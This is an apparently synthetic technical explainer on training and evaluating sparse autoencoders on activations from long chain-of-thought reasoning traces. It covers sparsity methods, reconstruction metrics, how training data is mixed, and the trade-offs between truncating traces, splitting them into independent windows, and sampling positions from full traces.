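# Training and validating sparse autoencoders on long chain-of-thought activations

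## Reasoning traces, activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by looking inside it. The raw state is hard to read because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature in a good dictionary responds to only one recognisable thing.

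Researchers developed the method mostly on short pieces of ordinary web text. A reasoning model, however, writes a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Traces often run to thousands of tokens, which complicates every step of building a dictionary, from choosing the text to checking the finished features.

### Tokens, layers and traces

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads from and adds to a running sum called the residual stream. Here, "activation" means the vector that holds this sum for one token after one layer. An activation has 4,096 numbers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the output of its own much larger R1. A text of a thousand tokens gives a thousand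 activations per layer. The attention mechanism lets each token draw on all the tokens before it, so these activations are not independent. In a long reasoning trace, the activation at token 9,000 can still carry information from the problem statement at the top.

Text from R1-type models has three parts. The prompt states the problem. The thinking block, between an opening and a closing marker, contains the trace. The last part is a tidy solution, in mathematics usually with the answer in a box. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the markers to force the thinking block to stay empty, so that the same model skips the trace and goes straight to the solution.

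A reasoning trace reads like someone thinking aloud. In an example from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov et al., 2025), the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It begins by restating the task in the first person, then continues for about 1,500 tokens before reaching (3, π/2), which a textbook would reach in two lines. Words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" appear in the trace, seemingly where the model expresses uncertainty about a step or tries another approach.

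Models write longer reasoning traces on harder problems. Galichin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averages about 12,400 tokens on AIME 2024 (a difficult American school competition), 7,900 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 3,900 on MATH-500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty). They call these output tokens in one place and thinking tokens in another, so the figures may include the final solution.

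### The autoencoder

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis: a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and having only a few active at a time. If that is right, an activation is a weighted sum of a few directions, and the job is to find out which. An SAE tries to do this with two layers, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

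Here $x$ is the activation and $f$ is a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values; the simplest choice is the ReLU, which sets them to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its strength and adds the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number of columns is the width of the dictionary. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536, sixteen times the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

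With so many directions available, reconstruction alone would be easy and uninformative. The classic training loss therefore adds a price for using features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error, and the sum is the L1 penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

A toy case shows both terms at work. Let activations have three numbers, and let $x = (2,\ 1.28,\ 1.54)$. Suppose the encoder turns on two features, $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, each with strength 2, and the decoder's bias is zero. Then

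$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

The error is $(0,\ 0.08,\ -0.06)$, with a squared length of 0.01. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the penalty is 1.6 and the loss is 1.61. Lowering both strengths to 1.8 raises the squared error ninefold to 0.09, but reduces the penalty to 1.44 and the total loss to 1.53. Training therefore ends up at the worse reconstruction. This bias towards strengths that are too small is called shrinkage, and it is the main reason researchers looked for other ways to enforce sparsity.

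The L1 penalty can also shrink without the features becoming sparser, because halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the decoder's columns halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Some implementations prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder column at one. Galichin and colleagues instead multiply each feature's strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

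### Other ways to enforce sparsity

TopK drops the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the $k$ largest values for each token, set the rest to zero, and train on squared error alone. This eliminates shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of a dictionary's features died, meaning they stopped activating at some point in training. The researchers reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss in which dead features model the remaining error.

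TopK keeps $k$ values for every token, although some tokens plausibly carry more information than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $n \times k$ largest values across a training batch of $n$ tokens, so the number kept can vary by token. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two tokens, A with candidate values 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 0.1, and B with 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5.0 and 3.0 for A, and 1.0 and 0.3 for B. BatchTopK keeps 5.0, 3.0 and 2.5 for A and only 1.0 for B. In the trained SAEs, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

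After training, inputs no longer share a batch, so Bussmann and colleagues use a single global threshold. They calculate it by taking the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches and averaging these values. The threshold depends on the text in those batches, so an SAE whose threshold was set on web text could activate noticeably more or fewer features on a reasoning trace.

JumpReLU uses a threshold from the start, and a separate one for each feature:

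$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, pair it with a penalty on the number of active features, regardless of their strengths. In the toy case above, that penalty is $2\lambda$ at both strength 2 and strength 1.8, so shrinking does not reduce it. Because a count changes only in jumps, it gives gradient descent no slope for adjusting the thresholds. They therefore supply an estimated slope whenever a feature's value falls in a narrow band around its threshold. A drawback is that, as with L1, the researcher sets a coefficient and finds out only afterwards how many features are active, unless the penalty includes a target count.

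### Measures of reconstruction

L0 is the average number of active features per token. Lower means sparser.

Normalised squared error divides the SAE's squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$. Explained variance (EV) is one minus that:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Some papers report the normalised error as the "fraction of variance unexplained". The SAE of Galichin and colleagues has an L0 of 86 and an EV of 68.5%, so it activates about one feature in 760 and leaves nearly a third of the variance unexplained. Normalising divides the error by the variance of the activations, so the same absolute error gives a lower EV on text whose activations vary less. A difference between EV scores on web pages and on traces may partly reflect this.

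Added loss is the rise in the model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations during the forward pass. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who call it delta LM loss, treat it as their primary measure. A relative of it, loss recovered, appears in Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

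$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss with reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that almost any SAE scores well. If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with reconstructions 2.2 and the loss with zeros 12.0, loss recovered is 98%. Gao and colleagues got 98.2% for their SAE on GPT-4, but with its reconstructions in place, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

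A sparse autoencoder that scores well on one measure may not score well on the others. Squared error gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more, but the next token may depend on a direction along which they vary little. On the Gemma 2 2B model, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but had lower added loss only at the sparsest setting, 16 features per token. Good scores on both sparsity and reconstruction can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 by holding one direction for every possible activation, but such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model.

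Something like that limiting case happens at ordinary sizes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the width and L0 set to match. In the more realistic version, where some features are common and most are rare, all four kinds reached an EV of about 71%, but three of them, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the true features. TopK recovered 43%. The features the SAEs found were almost all among the most frequent.

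The bias towards frequent features is worrying for long traces. If TopK's 43% were simply the most frequent 43% of features, the cut-off in that setup would be roughly one activation per 1,100 tokens. A feature that activates once in a 12,400-token trace, such as where the model abandons an approach, would fall well below that. This is a rough extrapolation from synthetic data with 100 dimensions, not a measured limit.

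Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations with some components fixed at, or tied to, random values. These SAEs reached an EV of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained ones. The loosest variant was not entirely random, because its feature directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from where they started. Even so, a gap of 0.06 is small for a measure that is supposed to show that learning the directions matters. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs and call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" as a test. It seems right to treat every measure defined here the same way.

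### From text to tested features

The first step is to obtain text. For web pages, this mostly means downloading them, and the model can then process the finished text quickly because it handles the tokens in parallel (prefill). For reasoning traces, a reasoning model first has to generate the text one token at a time (decode). The researcher also has to choose between traces from the model being studied and traces generated by another model.

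Next, the researcher cuts the text into training windows, which are fixed-length runs of consecutive tokens that the model processes together. Gao and colleagues used windows of 64 tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues used 128. For reasoning models, Galichin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used 1,024. An average AIME trace fills twelve 1,024-token windows, and if the model processes each one separately, the last eleven start partway through the reasoning, without the problem statement.

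The model then processes each window, and the researcher records the activation at the chosen layer for every token. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B take up about 100 megabytes for an average AIME trace.

The recorded activations go into an activation buffer, from which training draws shuffled batches. Shu and colleagues note that without shuffling, an SAE can pick up patterns that come only from the order of the data. Training can also pass over the same stored activations several times, which is called replay. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that beyond a certain buffer size, replay preserves reconstruction quality and cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64, though the full set of runs behind that result used web text. Thousands of neighbouring tokens in a reasoning trace concern the same problem, so a buffer full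 of traces covers far fewer problems than its size suggests.

During training, the SAE processes one activation at a time. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that, for BatchTopK, this amounts to assuming that the feature strengths of different tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution. That assumption is implausible for a reasoning trace, where a single line of argument can run for hundreds of tokens.

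The last step is to check the autoencoder, first with the measures above and then by testing what individual features respond to and how amplifying them changes the model's output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues and Galichin and colleagues both computed their reconstruction scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. An average over windows of that length can hide an error that grows with trace depth, meaning an activation's token position in the trace.

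## Reasoning traces, ordinary text or a mixture as training data

Researchers have trained SAEs for reasoning models on web pages, chat logs, reasoning traces and mixtures of these. The choice affects which features an SAE learns, because its dictionary has a limited number of them and training allocates them to whatever most reduces the average reconstruction error. A pattern that is common in traces but absent from web pages may therefore get its own feature when the SAE is trained on traces, but not when it is trained on web pages.

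A rough calculation shows the effect of the mixture. Suppose a feature lowers the squared error by $g$ on each token where it is active. Let $w$ be the share of training tokens that come from traces, $p_T$ the fraction of trace tokens on which the feature is active, and $p_O$ the same fraction for other text. Averaged over the dataset, the feature lowers the error by

$$g\,[\,w\,p_T + (1-w)\,p_O\,]$$

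A feature for the moment where a model abandons an approach might be active on one trace token in 2,000 and never on web text, while a feature for cookie notices might be active on one web token in 4,000 and never in traces. If $g$ is the same for both, an even mixture favours the first feature, at $g/4{,}000$ against $g/8{,}000$. With traces at a fifth of the tokens, the order reverses, to $g/10{,}000$ against $g/5{,}000$. The two are equal when traces make up a third of the tokens. Real training doesn't rank features this neatly, because features overlap and jointly reconstruct the activations. But in the synthetic experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs found almost only the most frequent features, so frequency clearly matters a lot.

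Text with larger activations also influences training more than its share of the tokens would suggest. The loss squares the reconstruction error, so if activations have a 20% larger norm on one kind of text, the same relative error produces a 44% larger squared error.

Traces seem to activate different features from the text around them. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire saw a strong shift in the distribution of features between the prompt, the trace and the final response, but gives no figure for its size. The boundary between prompt and trace also fell later than the thinking marker. More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", usually followed by a restatement of the question. Steering R1 from the first token of the trace failed, and worked only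 after this stock opening. Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. If that is right, a dataset made up mainly of the first few hundred tokens of each trace contains a lot of prompt-like text in place of reasoning.

### Own and borrowed traces

A model computes the same activations, apart from rounding, whether it generates a text or later reads the same text from the start. Traces the model generated and traces from another source therefore differ only in the texts they contain. A trace from another source may continue with "Wait" at a point where the model under study would have given its answer. Every later activation then comes from a context that this model would rarely generate.

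Galichin and colleagues used traces that are borrowed in this sense. They come from OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset of DeepSeek-R1 traces on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, while the model under study is the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The mismatch is mild because DeepSeek fine-tuned the small model on R1's output, so its own traces largely resemble R1's. Traces from an unrelated model would match less well. Goodfire used OpenR1-Math, another dataset of R1 traces, for one of its SAEs, but the model under study was R1 itself, so those count as the model's own traces.

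For a second model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, Galichin and colleagues took the text from the model's original training dataset. The model learned to imitate this text but didn't write it, so the text falls between the model's own output and borrowed text. The model may also have memorised some of the text, in which case its activations could differ from those on a problem it has never seen.

The description by Cheng and colleagues leaves open whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote the traces for their SAE or read ones that came with the problems.

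The obvious reason to borrow another model's traces is to save the compute needed to generate new ones. Galichin and colleagues trained on about 500 million tokens of traces. At the average lengths they report for their model, that is about 40,000 traces on AIME problems or 128,000 on MATH-500 problems. None of the releases described here includes a measurement of how borrowing affects reconstruction. A simple test would be to train one SAE on borrowed traces and another on the model's own traces for the same problems, then score both on held-out traces from the model.

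### Subject matter and chat templates

Trace datasets lean towards mathematics, where answers are easy to check. OpenR1-Math contains only mathematics, as does DeepMath-103K, the set of 103,000 problems, mostly from Math StackExchange, that Cheng and colleagues used. A single subject gives the SAE many examples of each pattern within it, but some properties then always occur together. If every trace in the dataset is about mathematics and no other text is, one feature can represent both "mathematics" and "reasoning aloud", and the training loss would not favour separate features. Adding traces on other subjects and mathematical text without traces, such as textbook solutions, would help to separate the two.

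The mixture used by Galichin and colleagues has a weaker version of the same problem. Half of it is reasoning traces on several technical subjects, and the other half is everyday chat.

Researchers also have to choose whether to keep the chat template in reasoning traces. The template consists of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends, where the model's turn begins and, in R1-type models, where the thinking block opens and closes. Web pages have no such markers. If a researcher strips them from a trace, only the wording indicates that the text is part of a thinking block, and the model's activations may not match those in normal use.

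Keeping the markers creates a different problem, because some tokens, typically the first in a text, have activations with norms many times larger than the rest, and a squared-error loss gives them far more weight. For *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) put a begin-of-text marker before every document but excluded the activations of the begin and end markers from training. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Gemma Scope suites for Google's Gemma models also exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen-Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, filters out activations above an unspecified norm.

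For reasoning traces, filtering tokens by activation norm looks safer than filtering out markers. Goodfire found unusually strong activations on ordinary words towards the end of R1's "Okay, so…" opening, and dropping only the markers would leave these in the data.

### Published recipes

Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE on a billion tokens, half from OpenThoughts-114k and half from LMSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. If they drew evenly on the 114,000 OpenThoughts samples, each contributed about 4,400 tokens, so the training data included text well past the samples' openings. They used layer 19 for their main results and also trained SAEs on layers 13, 15, 17, 21 and 23.

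Galichin and colleagues report different scores for the main SAE in their preprint and in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. The preprint gives an L0 of 86 and an EV of 68.5%, as in the previous section, while the AAAI version gives an L0 of 85 and an EV of 84.2%. The unexplained share therefore falls by half, from 31.5% to 15.8%. The numbered features and the steering results are the same in both versions, so this is probably the same SAE with the scores calculated differently, but neither version writes out the formula for EV.

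The same researchers used another recipe to find out which features come from the text and which from the model. They first trained an SAE for base Llama-3.1-8B on SlimPajama, a large collection of web pages, books, code and papers. They chose it over the chat logs here because it is closer to the base model's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the SAE for the reasoning model and for the traces, making one change at a time and using 30% of the original number of training tokens for each. Fine-tuning an existing SAE therefore takes less compute than training one from scratch, but they report no EV for the fine-tuned SAEs.

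Cheng and colleagues trained two SAEs, a Thinking SAE on 108 million tokens from text with reasoning traces and a NoThinking SAE on 65 million tokens from text without them. The Thinking SAE's data covers 103,000 problems, so it averages about 1,050 tokens per problem, or roughly one training window each. If they took one window per problem, from the start, the Thinking SAE was trained mostly on the openings of traces, including the stock phrases that Goodfire noticed in R1.

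The two SAEs differ in their training settings as well as their text. Cheng and colleagues made four passes over the Thinking activations in batches of 1,024, and three passes over the NoThinking activations in batches of 128. If the batch size counts activations, the NoThinking SAE took about 3.6 times as many training steps on much less data. Differences between the two dictionaries could therefore come from the training settings or the amount of data as well as from the presence of a trace.

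Goodfire trained one SAE on general reasoning, using a custom dataset that it also released, and another on mathematics, using OpenR1-Math. Judging by the file names, both use layer 37. Goodfire warns in the model card that its first upload of the "logic" SAE, presumably the general one, was incorrect and that it replaced the file on 17 April, so earlier copies may be the wrong version.

OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* is the release best suited to a study of mixtures. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on three mixtures. According to the folder names, these were 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, 800 million of OpenR1-Math, and 400 million of each. The total stays fixed, so only the text changes. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAE features, dates the release to February 2025 on its page *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*.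 Its page for the even mixture, *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, lists 32,768 features, the JumpReLU activation function and a window of 1,024 tokens, the same as in the work of He and colleagues.

Neuronpedia's configuration page for a traces-only version of these SAEs lists SlimPajama as the dataset, although the folder name gives SlimPajama's share as zero. The dataset field looks like a default that nobody changed, so the folder names are a better guide to the training data.

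Many other SAEs that researchers might use on reasoning models were trained only on ordinary text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all of them base models except the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-27B. Alibaba Cloud says these SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares open suites and lists the training text for Gemma Scope 2, the suite for the Gemma 3 models, as proprietary. The paper also introduces SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use, but these SAEs were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages.

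SAEs are often trained on activations from the model being studied, but with generic text as input. EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* also lists FineWeb-Edu as its dataset, although it is for a reasoning model. (A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a sublayer's output from its input.) *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) studies reasoning in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B with SAEs trained on a sample of the pretraining text for SmolLM2, an unrelated small model. Such an SAE can still have features that are active on reasoning traces, but training on generic text does little to encourage features that occur only there.

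A dash in the table means that the sources named here give no figure.

| Source | Model and layer | Training text | Tokens | Features | Sparsity | Reported EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | Half LMSys-Chat-1M, half OpenThoughts-114k | 1B | 65,536 | L0 85 or 86 | 84.2% or 68.5% |
| Goodfire, general | DeepSeek-R1, 37 | Custom reasoning dataset | – | – | – | – |
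| Goodfire, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1, 37 | OpenR1-Math | – | – | – | – |
| OpenMOSS, three versions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, including 15 and 23 | SlimPajama, OpenR1-Math, or half of each | 800M | 32,768 | JumpReLU, L0 – | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 13 | DeepMath-103K with traces | 108M | 65,536 | TopK, 20 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, NoThinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 13 | DeepMath-103K without traces | 65M | 65,536 | TopK, 20 | – |
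| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B base, all | SlimPajama | – | 32K or 128K | L0 about 50 | Roughly 64–76% at three layers, mean not subtracted |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all | Pretraining text | 0.5B | 32K to 128K | L0 50 or 100 | – |

The last column is the table's weak point because it gives an EV for only one of the SAEs trained on traces, and it lists two values for that one.

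### Scores on a different text or model

He and colleagues point out that transferring an SAE can involve a change in the language model, the training text or the task. They cite earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which only the text changed. SAEs trained on that model's activations for pretraining-style data also worked well on instruction-following tasks.

Their own test changed both the model and the text. They took SAEs trained on base Llama-3.1-8B with SlimPajama and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,000 chat histories from the WildChat dataset. They tested 64 SAEs, two for each of the 32 layers, and found no significant rise in added loss or L0 except at the last layer. For the wider SAE at layer 15, the added loss was 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the Instruct model.

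He and colleagues attribute the better result on the fine-tuned model to the chat task, which they think is more robust to the errors that the SAE introduces. They don't claim that the SAE suits this model better than the base model it was trained on, which would be odd. The design can't settle the matter, because it tests the SAE only on the base model with its usual text and on the fine-tuned model with chats. Testing it on the base model with chats and on the fine-tuned model with SlimPajama would separate the effect of the model from that of the text.

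The stable L0 is more informative. After training, He and colleagues use the training text to set a fixed threshold for each TopK SAE, so L0 could have drifted on the chats. It stayed the same at layer 15, which is some evidence that thresholds set on web text also work on other text. But chats differ less from web text than a 10,000-token trace does, and instruction tuning may change a model less than training on R1's traces does.

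In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs directly on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B so that others could compare them with the SAEs for the base model.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independent release, provides a more direct measurement on reasoning traces. Its developer trained TopK SAEs on computer code and scored them on traces. After 50 million tokens of code, the score was 8.5% below the reference, and after another 60 million it was 16% below. More training on code apparently made the SAEs worse on traces. The calculation at the start of this section would predict this, since features useful only for traces do not reduce the training loss on code. These are the developer's own figures for one model, and the score, "recon-τ", is not a standard reconstruction measure, so the direction of the change is more useful than its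 size.

A much better test would be to score each of the three OpenMOSS versions, at the same layer, on held-out SlimPajama and on held-out traces. The six scores would show how much an SAE loses on the type of text it was not trained on, and whether the even mixture gets most of the benefit of both. OpenMOSS published no such scores with the weights, and the model card contains only the licence. Galichin and colleagues don't split their EV by type of text either, so their figure could combine a good score on chat with a poor one on traces, or the reverse.

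### Why explained variance differs between traces and web text

Suppose someone ran those six tests and found an EV of 75% on web text and 67% on traces. The SAE may still reconstruct both equally well, because EV is relative to the variance of the activations. A squared error of 20 on each would give these scores if the variance were 80 on web text and 60 on traces. Whether traces do vary less would have to be measured, and the answer could depend on the layer and on how many subjects the traces cover.

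Mixtures add a twist. The variance of a mixture includes the distance between the averages of its parts. For an even mixture of chat and traces,

$$V_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(V_{\text{chat}} + V_{\text{trace}}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|\bar{x}_{\text{chat}} - \bar{x}_{\text{trace}}\|_2^2$$

An SAE's explained variance (EV) can be higher on an even mixture of chat and reasoning traces than on either part alone. Suppose the activations from each part have a variance of 60 and the squared distance between the two averages is 80. The mixture then has a variance of 80. If the squared error is 20 throughout, EV is 67% on the chat, 67% on the traces and 75% on the mixture. The mixture's EV is higher because it also counts the difference between chat and traces, which an SAE can capture easily.

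Definitions vary as well. He and colleagues divide by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean first. Since

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2 + \|\bar{x}\|_2^2,$$

their denominator is larger whenever the mean isn't zero, and the same SAE scores higher. A switch of this kind could explain the two figures from Galichin and colleagues. For EV to rise from 68.5% to 84.2%, the denominator would have to double, which requires the squared length of the mean to be about equal to the variance. That is a guess about the cause, and nothing in either version confirms it.

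The activations with very large norms at the start of a text can have an equally large effect. In a window of 1,024 tokens, for example, the first token might contribute 1,000 to the variance and the other 1,023 tokens 1 each. The first token's activation is nearly the same every time, so an SAE might reconstruct it perfectly while leaving 30% of the variance on the other tokens unexplained. EV would then be 70% without the first token and 85% with it. In windows of 128 tokens, where first tokens are eight times as common, it would be 97% with the first token included. Two researchers could thus report 70% and 97% for SAEs that reconstruct ordinary tokens equally well.

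Excluding start tokens removes most of the distortion from extreme activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scores 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text in 128-token windows, using both the usual measure and one meant to leave out extreme values. For a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 38, the unexplained share is 22.6% by the usual measure and 23.8% by the other. For one with an L0 of 76, the figures are 18.6% and 19.7%. These gaps are small, which is consistent with Gemma Scope dropping start tokens. The gap might be larger for R1, where ordinary words near the start of the trace can also have extreme activations.

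A fairer way to judge an SAE on traces is to compare it with an SAE of the same width and L0 that was trained on traces, scoring both on the same tokens. The variance then cancels out of the comparison because it is the same for both. Reporting the squared error and variance separately for each kind of text would also show readers which of the two had changed.

Added loss has no such denominator, but it also depends on the text, as the lower figure for chats suggests. A trace repeats numbers, formulas and phrases from its earlier steps, so many of its tokens are probably easy to predict even from an inaccurate reconstruction. The average added loss could therefore stay low even if the SAE fails on the few tokens that determine which approach the model tries next.

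## Cutting long traces into training sequences

Most reasoning traces are longer than a training window. A researcher can keep only the start of each trace (truncation), cut the trace into windows that the model processes separately, or run the model on the whole trace and record activations at a sample of positions. This choice determines which parts of a trace enter the training data and how much of the earlier text each activation can reflect.

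### Truncation, independent windows and full-trace sampling

Traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME 2024 average 12,400 tokens. This example uses a trace of that length and a window of 1,024 tokens. To keep the numbers simple, it counts the problem statement as the first part of the trace.

Truncation keeps the first 1,024 tokens, or 8% of the trace. Their activations match those in normal use because the preceding text is the same. But the rest of the trace is missing, including the point where the model stops reasoning and writes its solution. An SAE can't learn a feature that is active only in the missing part, however many truncated traces the researcher adds. Truncation also removes a larger share of the trace on hard problems than on easy ones. It keeps 26% of an average MATH-500 trace, which has 3,900 tokens.

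Cutting the trace into independent windows covers every token, with twelve full windows and 112 tokens left over. But the model processes each window as a complete text, so no activation can depend on more than 1,023 earlier tokens. Token 9,000 of the trace is token 808 of the ninth window, so its activation depends on 807 earlier tokens instead of 8,999. Those 807 tokens don't include the problem statement or anything the model worked out in the first 8,192 tokens. If the text at that point is "but that contradicts the earlier result", and the result is in an earlier window, the activation can't represent which result it was.

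Only the activations in the first window match those in normal use, so splitting a trace into independent windows yields no more of these than truncation does. The later windows add 11,376 activations computed from an incomplete context. These are still useful for features that depend on the last few dozen tokens, such as one for matrix notation, but much less useful for a feature that tracks whether the model is on its first approach or its third.

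Running the model on the whole trace avoids the problem. The researcher can then record activations at 1,024 random positions, about one token in twelve, each computed with all the earlier text as context. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the total computation is just under a fifth higher than with independent windows, by a standard estimate. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of pairs rises from 6.3 million to 77 million, but most of the computation per token doesn't depend on the length of the text. A bigger drawback is that the model must process 12,400 tokens to yield 1,024 activations. Recording every position would avoid that waste but take twelve times the storage.

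| Method | Tokens the model processes | Activations recorded | Most earlier tokens in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1,024 | 1,024, all from the start | 1,023 |
| Independent windows | 12,400 | 12,400 | 1,023 |
| Full-trace sampling | 12,400 | 1,024, spread over the trace | 12,399 |

Overlapping windows are a compromise. If a new 1,024-token window starts every 512 tokens, the researcher can discard the activations from the first half of every window after the first. Each activation kept from the later windows then has at least 512 earlier tokens as context. However, the model processes most tokens twice, and the later windows still lack the problem statement.

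A longer window is the more direct remedy. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source library for training SAEs, says that longer windows give better SAEs but slow training, though it gives no measurements. The ready-made datasets it lists have windows of 128 to 8,192 tokens, and the longest would hold two thirds of the AIME trace.

*OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, an independent release on Hugging Face, uses chunks of up to 8,192 tokens with a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, but its text comes from a general pretraining collection and an instruction dataset. The OpenMOSS SAE for OpenR1-Math does use reasoning traces, but Neuronpedia lists a window of only 1,024 tokens.

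The feature pages for that SAE use even shorter text, 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. They show how a feature responds with at most 127 earlier tokens of context, but it may respond differently thousands of tokens into a trace.

### The methods behind two published SAEs

Galichin et al. and Cheng et al. both report a sequence length of 1,024 tokens, so neither group appears to have run its model on whole traces. In describing their training setups, neither group says whether it truncated the traces or cut them into windows, but the token totals provide some evidence.

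The average of about 4,400 tokens per trace suggests that Galichin and colleagues did not truncate their traces, since truncation would have required more than four passes over the same openings and they mention no repeats. Independent windows, or several random excerpts from each trace, fit this average better. Checking their released training code could confirm this.

Cheng and colleagues used an average of roughly one window per problem, which looks more like truncation. But the average is slightly above 1,024 tokens, so taking one window per problem can't fully explain it. Cutting traces into independent windows could also have produced their 108 million tokens from about a fifth of the problems, if the traces averaged 5,000 tokens. It remains unclear which method was used for either SAE.

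If Cheng and colleagues did truncate their traces, some differences between the Thinking and NoThinking SAEs' dictionaries could come from the truncation. Their NoThinking text averages about 630 tokens per problem, so most of it probably fits in a window without being cut. The NoThinking SAE would then have learned from complete solutions with boxed answers, while the Thinking SAE would have learned from traces that mostly break off before the solution.

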